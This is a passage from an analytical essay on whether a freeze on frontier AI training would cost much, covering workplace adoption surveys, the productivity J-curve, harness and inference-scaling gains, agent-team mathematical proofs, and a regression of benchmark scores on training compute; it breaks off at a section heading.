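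To look for the gap in individual tasks, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which involved AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". About 40 per cent of tasks had adoption rates above 20 per cent, but fewer than 3 per cent had rates above 50 per cent, and none exceeded 70 per cent.

They also compared actual AI use in each occupation with the use expected from earlier ratings of how much AI could help there. Only 8 per cent of receptionists used AI, against an expected 54 per cent, and 17 per cent of medical secretaries did, against an expected 61 per cent. The expected figures are based on the average relationship between the ratings and actual use across all occupations, so the comparison shows which occupations lag behind others, but not how far all occupations fall short of what AI could do.

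### Little effect on profits so far

Company surveys show a similar contrast between wide use and small effects. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people worldwide. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. Although 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier.

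Stanford HAI also reports that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025. McKinsey's series has the same figure, so both probably come from one survey and do not confirm each other. Stanford HAI found that AI agent use was below 10 per cent in nearly every business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives only slightly higher figures for 2026, when 12 per cent of McKinsey's respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the leading function, and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

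For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. A saving of about 2 per cent of working hours would be hard for an executive to notice, particularly if employees spend part of it on breaks or on checking their work more carefully.

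### Why organisations are slow to use AI

A general-purpose model has no information about a company's customers, contracts or stock until someone connects it to the company's data. Confidentiality rules often prevent this, which may be why clerical workers use AI much less than would be expected from their tasks. In a survey of small-business workers reported by MHL News (*Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*), 47 per cent named privacy or security as a barrier.

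Liability is a related problem. Bick and colleagues found unexpectedly low use in prescribing treatments, ordering medical tests and checking documents for compliance. A mistake in any of these tasks can harm someone, and the professional who signed the document is responsible for it. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but the professional would still be responsible for them.

In an essay quoted in Willison (2024), *Is AI progress slowing down?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl emphasise reliability. A system may be able to do a task but still fail too often to work unsupervised, like a food delivery app that works only 80 per cent of the time. Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time. A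 company using such an agent then needs an employee to check every case, which uses up much of the saving from automation.

Many workers have also had little help in learning to use AI. About one in ten of the small-business workers had been offered formal training, and 41 per cent said it was unclear how AI applied to their business. Experience seems to increase use. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Keen people tend to start earlier, so this difference alone doesn't prove that they learned from experience. However, workers were also more likely to use AI for a given task if AI was common in their other tasks, even when the researchers allowed for differences in enthusiasm.

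Redesigning work is probably the slowest change. An insurer can give its claims staff a chatbot in an afternoon, but to let an AI agent settle simple claims, it has to decide which claims count as simple, give the agent access to payment systems, assign someone to handle the exceptions and change what the remaining staff do. In Gallup's surveys, only 26 per cent of employees said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI. Among employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

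### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in the adoption of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. The large rise in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

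A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is in much the same position as a factory owner who switched from steam to electricity but kept the old layout. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who first adopted electricity often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. They gained much more when each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter single-storey buildings. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked.

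The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later explained why such a change can at first look like a failure when measured by official statistics. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work. Its measured output falls by about 5 per cent, because the statistics don't count a better process as a product. Some years later, it produces 10 per cent more than at the start with the same staff. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it rises above its old level.

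The J-curve makes McKinsey's flat profit figures hard to interpret, because companies that are still paying for a reorganisation and companies that are gaining nothing from AI would both report no extra profit. Gallup's low figures for plans and transformed work suggest that many employers have not begun reorganising. If so, their gains are still some way off.

The comparison with electricity has limits. Companies can receive a new model through a software update, and Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Electricity also became cheaper and motors improved during the forty years David described. Part of that delay therefore came from waiting for better technology, and the same may be true of AI.

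### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful applications, and both from adoption, when people and institutions change what they do. The speed of adoption depends on how quickly organisations and laws change, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A sudden jump in capability would therefore not bring a sudden jump in economic effects.

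This seems to imply that a freeze on training would sacrifice few benefits for years, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend one. They prefer to make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. They think AI's dangers, like its benefits, come largely from its use, in which case a freeze would also prevent less harm.

The National argues that a slowdown would benefit businesses by giving them time to work through an enormous backlog of worthwhile uses. Companies do have such a backlog, but they can work through it whether or not new models appear. If training stopped, the gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for would narrow partly because AI had stopped improving, which benefits nobody in itself. A freeze would speed up adoption only if it changed what companies do. It might persuade those waiting for the next model to start now, or make AI cheaper by freeing chips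 from training. About 20 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

### Whether better models drive adoption

The main objection is that companies adopt AI because newer models are more reliable, so part of the adoption gap is a gap in capability. This could happen in the way described by Bick and colleagues' model of adoption, in which a worker uses AI for a task when the gain exceeds the burden of adopting it, including learning time and obstacles such as data rules. If AI saves two hours a month on a task and the burden is equivalent to three, the worker won't use it. The same worker would use a better AI model that saves four hours, even though the burden hasn't changed.

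Bick and colleagues found that adoption varies widely among people doing the same task, and that it depends much more on the person than on the task. All of these workers could choose from the same models, so the variation shows that people and workplaces affect adoption. But a comparison at a single date provides little evidence of how adoption would change if every model improved.

The share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. Agents improved greatly over that year, which may explain the rise among large organisations. Smaller organisations had access to the same agents, so better models were evidently not enough to get more of them to scale up their use.

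The share of firms using AI has also changed about as firms planned. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 per cent were, according to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Stronger models came out during that time but apparently drew in few firms that had not already planned to start. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though a count of firms does not show whether existing users moved from chatbots to agents.

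The survey behind the St. Louis Fed's figures offers a more direct test. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, and the share saved by using it rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. That is about 0.39 hours saved per assisted hour at the start and 0.35 at the end. Models improved a great deal over this period, but reported savings grew because people used AI for more of their work, not because they saved more per assisted hour. Better models may still be the reason people used AI more, and newer users may have started with tasks that suit it less well. Workers also have trouble judging how much time they save, as Becker and colleagues found with programmers.

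### A freeze in 2023, 2025 or today

Another way to estimate what a freeze would prevent is to imagine one at a past date and ask which of today's uses of AI would not exist. Suppose no developer could release a better model after that date, but companies could still build software around the old ones. This freeze is stricter than a ban on larger training runs, which might allow developers to improve existing models in other ways.

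If frontier training had been frozen in early 2023, GPT-4 would still be the best model. Much of today's use would still be possible, though less reliable, since the most common uses are writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Only 6 per cent of the small-business users in the survey reported by MHL News automate whole workflows. But the coding agents that Microsoft's engineers use would probably not exist. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, a small fraction of what a long agent request needs.

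A freeze in early 2025 would have preserved much more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that workers were already saving 1.6 per cent of their hours in the first quarter of that year, compared with 2.2 per cent in spring 2026. If savings had held steady after the freeze, workers would now be saving about a quarter less time than they do. The loss would have been smaller if adoption had continued to grow.

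That average does not show the large loss in software. AI tools from early 2025 slowed down the experienced programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial. Agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12 to 66 per cent in a year, according to Claw Times' account of the Stanford index. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Few of those projects would have been practical with the models of early 2025.

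A freeze today would remove nothing that people now use, and the only loss would be uses that do not exist yet. The size of the adoption gap measures how much present capability is idle, but it can't be used to predict what the next models would make possible. The gap was equally wide in early 2025, and better models still turned out to be necessary for programming, though largely unnecessary for office work.

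### Separating wider adoption from better models

A simple projection can separate the two sources of future gains. It follows the formula that Bick and colleagues use, in a form that treats all work together:

share of hours saved = share of hours assisted × hours saved per assisted hour

For spring 2026 this gives 0.063 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 per cent. The share of hours assisted has been rising by about 1.25 points a year, which would bring it to about 12.5 per cent by 2031. Suppose it reaches only 10 per cent under a freeze, because some of the recent growth came from better models. Suppose also that better models raise the saving from 0.35 to 0.5 hours per assisted hour if training continues. Nobody has measured either effect, so all the 2031 numbers are assumptions.

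| Scenario | Hours assisted | Hours saved per assisted hour | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026, from survey data | 6.3% | 0.35 | 2.2% |
| 2031, freeze on new models | 10% (assumed) | 0.35 (assumed) | 3.5% |
| 2031, better models only widen use | 12.5% (recent trend) | 0.35 (assumed) | 4.4% |
| 2031, better models also save more time | 12.5% (recent trend) | 0.50 (assumed) | 6.3% |

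In the last scenario, the share of hours saved grows by about 4 percentage points. Adoption that would happen anyway contributes 1.3 points, adoption encouraged by better models contributes 0.9, and larger savings per assisted hour contribute 1.9. About a third of the growth would remain under a freeze. If better models increase adoption but not savings per assisted hour, about 60 per cent would remain, and if adoption continues at its recent pace without better models, all of it would. The projection leaves out new products, scientific discoveries and work that agents complete without a person. Including them would probably increase the estimated losses from a freeze.

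The second premise of the argument is that a freeze would keep most of the gains. With these adoption figures, that is true over five years only if the saving per assisted hour stays below about 0.38. A small improvement over today's 0.35 would make the premise false, and workers reported slightly more than 0.38 in late 2024. The premise is more likely to hold over a shorter period, since organisations could spend much of it learning to use the models they already have.

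## How far existing models can improve without larger training runs

In the five-year projection, a freeze on new models kept the time saved at 0.35 hours per assisted hour. That may be too pessimistic, because developers can get better work from a model without training a larger one. They can give it tools, write better instructions, let it reason longer or run many copies at once. These methods mostly use inference compute, which a ban on large training runs does not restrict.

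### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning

Developers call the program that surrounds a model a scaffold or harness. When the model writes a request for a calculator or a web search, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Developers can also add to this input through the prompt, by including a few solved examples or by storing written procedures for recurring jobs, such as checking an invoice, and having the harness insert the right one. Tools and prompts make each request longer and somewhat more expensive, but they need little or no training, so a ban on large training runs would hardly affect them.

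AI models can also write harnesses for each other. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses that raised the scores of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, without changing its parameters. The harnesses were better when the models writing them reasoned more, though most of the gain came from moving from low to medium effort. The useful harnesses sorted questions by type, enforced the required answer format and solved some parts with ordinary code. During a freeze, the best existing model could write harnesses for cheaper models, but no stronger model would be available to write them for the best one.

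Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters through a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, but that can still be a lot for a very large model. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and 1 per cent of that is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). Under that rule, fine-tuning Grok 4 would be legal only if it took less than about 0.02 per cent of the original compute.

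### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a test of factual knowledge may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into a common unit and made the first systematic estimate of what such methods are worth. Suppose a model trained with compute C performs better once it has a new tool. If reaching the same performance without the tool would take training compute C′, then:

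compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the tool helps as much as training with five times the compute. At the recent pace, training compute grows by about that much in a year.

One of the examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests was over 20. On translation it hardly improved, even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues made similar comparisons using results from other researchers' papers:

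| Method | Compute-equivalent gain, on tests where it helped | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | 0.1% | about the same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 at best | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | about 9 | none | 10 times |
| A second model choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
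| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | none | 80 times |
| Training on instructions and human ratings | over 130 | 0.3% | about the same |

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. These figures probably overstate the typical benefit, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. Training on instructions and human ratings, for example, brought no gain on many other language tests. The measure is also unreliable where extra training compute barely helps, because even a small improvement then appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. On a mathematics test, one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting appeared equivalent to 1.2 million times the training compute, which Davidson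 and colleagues found implausible.

Multiplying the gains would also be wrong. Toolformer's 20-fold gain and the 9-fold gain from step-by-step reasoning would make 180-fold, or more than three years of growth in training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several methods serve the same task, but they had too little data to measure this. Eli and Joel tried to forecast the combined gain in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* and described much of their work as guesswork.

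A method's gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, replaces the single number with a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method and compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with the old method and compute C. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be wrong for a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often benefited more, so a freeze on model size would also limit what later methods could add.

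The estimates are from 2023, and most of the methods are now standard. Today's models already have tools, instruction training and step-by-step reasoning, so those gains can't be repeated. Later methods brought further gains. Ruiloba Portilla reports a gain of about 10 on some science and mathematics tests for reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024. These models write out long chains of reasoning and correct their own mistakes before answering.

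### Longer reasoning

Inference scaling means using more compute on each task when the model runs. Ten times as many tokens of reasoning take at least ten times the compute. A ban on large training runs would not stop inference scaling, but the ability to use long reasoning comes from training. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. Existing models would keep that ability under a ban, though a strict limit on post-training might stop developers from improving it.

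Ruiloba Portilla used public test results to estimate how far inference can replace training. To score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. In every period studied, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. A smaller model can therefore catch up with a somewhat larger one, but not with one trained on a thousand times the compute.

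*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points, though the test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12 points. But on a test of medical conversations, over 600 times as many tokens added only 0.3 points, and nearly doubling an already large limit for software repairs did no better.

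Newer models generally scored higher when given large amounts of inference compute, solving harder tasks more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. Better training therefore increases what extra inference can achieve, so a freeze on training would lose some of the benefit of inference scaling.

More tokens also help less when a model has started in the wrong direction. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents assigned to improve other models through post-training. On a test of school mathematics, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents kept refining their original strategy when they needed a different one.

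Developers can also raise performance through more reinforcement learning, but this may be expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Ord's estimate that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The article replies that the data are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Some of that fall comes from improvements in chips and software, which would continue under a freeze, and some from newly trained models that do the same work more cheaply.

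### Repeated attempts and the checker

If a model can do a task only occasionally, it can try many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the checker is always right. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a reliable checker can identify correct answers, users can get more reliable results from a model by using more inference compute. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs five attempts on average.

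Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. On each attempt, the model has a 20 per cent chance of producing a correct answer and an 8 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that the checker accepts. The user receives the first accepted answer, which is correct with probability 0.20/0.28, or about 71 per cent. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

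| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect checker | Correct, faulty checker | Wrong answer accepted, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% |

The problem is worse on hard tasks. If the model succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, the same checker would accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one. The attempts may also not be independent. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate is still 20 per cent, but repeated attempts don't solve any more tasks.

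McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a checker by telling models in one set of runs whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points when models received this feedback and by 9 points when they did not. The 9-point gain is optimistic because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, and a user without a checker would have to guess which one that was.

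Programmers have automatic tests, and mathematicians have Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Even these can fail. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a bug it found in Lean that let a bogus short proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Much office work has no comparable checker. For example, a person has to read a report to judge whether it is good.

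### Teams of agents

In a typical agent team, a lead agent divides the job among other agents, which work at the same time. Anthropic found in 2025 that such a team beat a single agent by more than 90 per cent on an internal research test, according to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*. The company attributed most of the improvement to the team's greater token use, about 15 times that of an ordinary chat. It considered teams less suitable when each step depends on the others, as in much programming. Teams have since become better suited to such work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agents that built a prototype operating system over eight days.

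A team of agents can also save money by having cheaper models do most of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that a team with Claude Fable 5 as planner and the smaller Sonnet 5 doing the searches achieved 96 per cent of Fable 5's own performance on a web research test at 46 per cent of the cost. A training ban would not affect any of these arrangements, but a ban on new data centres might, because a thousand agents need many chips.

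*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to do alone what they could do with a harness still performed worse than a model of the same size with its harness, though larger models could narrow or close the gap. The paper's theoretical explanation, which depends on an unproved assumption in complexity theory, is that a harness that runs a search can solve problems that a model limited to a short chain of reasoning cannot. A harness can therefore partly substitute for a larger model, but users pay for the extra inference every time, a cost that training the model to work alone would avoid.

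### Two mathematical proofs

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It proves that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, based on Willison's calculation of $15 million for the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted. The actual cost of running the internal model is unknown, but executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

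The agents ran on a new internal model that OpenAI had been training only since 28 August and calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff switched the agents to a further trained version during the work. GPT-6 Astra only translated the finished proof into Lean, which took another 17 hours. OpenAI did not report a comparison run with 10,000 GPT-6 Astra agents, so it is unclear how much the new model contributed and whether an existing model could have found the proof with a team that large. OpenAI also did not say whether the new model took more training compute than earlier ones, so a compute cap might not have prevented it.

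Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence for the value of a harness. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the task was to rewrite his argument so that Lean could check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents did this in 11 days with about 6 billion output tokens, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $240,000.

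Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of theorems and the results each proof depends on. Agents used the map to choose their next task and find results to reuse. They also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. Better organisation apparently explains the success, although Anthropic did not say whether the failed attempts used exactly the same model.

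In November, a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents repeated the job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. The speed-up cannot be credited to the model alone, because the number of agents had also changed and Anthropic had already published the first proof. In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to ordinary users, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise another well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days.

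Formalising a known proof is also easier than finding a new one, because the agents can follow the published argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a lot about what formalisation can now do (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

### How companies document their demonstrations

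Companies often publish too little for outsiders to work out why a demonstration succeeded. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write the prompt. Google also did not define what counted as human help, or check whether the agents had copied code from the many student operating systems online. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

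Rabanser and colleagues do not dismiss such demonstrations, since ordinary benchmarks cannot cover projects this long. They credit Google for publishing the cost and the number of tokens. They also want shared standards for reporting these projects and independent evaluators to run them.

The two mathematics projects come closer to that standard. Anyone can check the published proofs, and both companies described what their staff did. Anthropic's staff wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. OpenAI's staff did more. They moved agents from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians working on related questions helped improve its models. A correct proof shows that the system succeeded, but only comparison runs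 could establish how much the model, the harness and the people each contributed.

### What would still improve under a training freeze

A ban on large training runs would fix the model's size, but its tools, instructions and checkers could still improve, and companies could run more copies of it. Society would therefore lose less from a freeze than if AI stayed exactly as it is. In the five-year projection, about a third of the growth in time saved remained under a freeze. That share would rise to half if better tools, instructions and checkers raised the saving from 0.35 to about 0.42 hours per assisted hour, assuming the 0.5 hours projected for continued training already includes such improvements.

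A freeze would also prevent less harm, because the same methods can make a model more dangerous after it has passed its safety tests. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searched for chemical procedures, wrote code for a laboratory robot and synthesised several substances. They recommend that evaluators test models with the best available tools and harnesses, and that developers apply safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvements.

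The added risk could grow faster than the added benefit in some fields. An attacker can usually tell quickly whether a break-in has worked, while most office workers have no such reliable way to check results. In a set of hacking exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Defenders can use the same methods, but they also have to repair the flaws they find.

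Developers could also use inference to train better models of the same size. In the process Ruiloba Portilla describes, a model reasons at length to produce good answers, and a successor learns to give similar answers with less reasoning. The successor then reasons at length to produce still better ones, and the cycle repeats. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for regulation depend on whether companies use the extra inference mainly to serve customers or for training of this kind. Companies could put the chips released by a freeze to either use.

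## Whether AI progress depends on ever more training compute

Better harnesses and longer reasoning can improve an existing model for some time, but the strongest models have also come from ever larger training runs. Whether progress needs those runs depends on what counts as progress. A company may need more compute to build a model better than any existing one, but less each year to match a model already built. Its customers may get most of the economic value from models well behind the best. A limit on training compute could therefore hold back frontier models but do little to stop existing abilities from becoming cheaper.

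### What raised the best scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Their data covered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, it included an estimate of training compute (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for lucky guesses.

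A score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so equal increases in compute cannot keep adding equal numbers of points. Mertens and colleagues therefore worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90 per cent has log-odds of about 2.2. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

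The period effect captures improvements that spread through the field over time. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, captures what one company consistently does better than others with the same compute, perhaps because of better data or private techniques. The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of b is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. With ten times the compute, its odds become 2.2 to 1, a score of about 69 per cent. Another tenfold increase raises the score to 83 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent, so each step adds fewer points although it takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

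Compute had a smaller effect among the larger models of the major developers, where b was 0.467. At that rate, ten times the compute raises a score of 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent. This estimate comes from just 61 models, but they resemble today's frontier models more than the full sample does.

Compute still accounts for most of the progress at the frontier, because companies added so much of it. Mertens and colleagues found that the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, while the best of their last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent. By their figures, GPT-4.5 took nearly 5,000 times as much compute to train. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 per cent at the start and end of the years they studied.

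| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model, start to end | Smallest model scoring 15%, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Improvements shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | about 0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The increase in compute alone would have raised the best score by more than it rose, but GPT-4.5 performed worse than its size and developer would predict. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only about a third of the differences in scores. Even within one company, some models needed about 40 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance.

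The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. OpenAI has not published one, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run publicly known by mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, the increase since Llama 2 was at most about 630-fold, and compute contributed 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, compute remained the main source of progress.

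The result also depends mostly on one test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the share attributed to compute was somewhat lower, at about 75 per cent. A regression also cannot fully separate the effect of compute from the effect of other improvements a company made while scaling up. If a developer hired better engineers in the same year it bought more chips, some of the engineers' contribution would count as an effect of compute.

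### Reasoning models since 2025

The most serious limitation is that the data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models because they did not know how much compute those models used while answering. When they added the ten back, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. Since March 2025, reasoning models have come to dominate the frontier, and developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

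Progress did not slow after that change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several ways of fitting the trend and finds that reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time, so the trend does not show how much each contributed.

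Larger training runs may have contributed little to AI progress in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that, largely without larger training runs, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5 to 25 per cent that year, and the best score on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 75 to 85 per cent. Among earlier models, those trained with ten times the compute scored about 12 points higher on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the ten points gained in 2025 would have taken nearly seven times the compute.

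Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning still use compute. When reports circulated in late 2024 that scaling was "hitting a wall", Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024). He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but argued that developers were still scaling by using more compute both during and after training. The evidence from 2025 therefore weakens the case that progress needs larger pretraining runs, but it gives much less support to the claim that progress could continue with a fixed total amount of compute.

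### Matching existing models with less compute

A company that only wants to match an earlier model needs far less compute than that model's developer did. The compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold among major developers during the period studied, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall about equally to improvements shared across the field and to techniques that individual companies kept to themselves.

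These savings also depend partly on earlier large runs. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the 50-fold comparison, by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. Minitron's compute figure covers only that short final training, and the larger model took far more. A freeze on new large runs would leave existing large models available to imitate, so matching their abilities would probably keep taking less compute. But developers would have no stronger model to imitate.

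Costs also seem to have fallen fastest for modest abilities. Models could score 15 per cent in January 2023, so that score is little help in estimating what a company would need to match the best model of 2026.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

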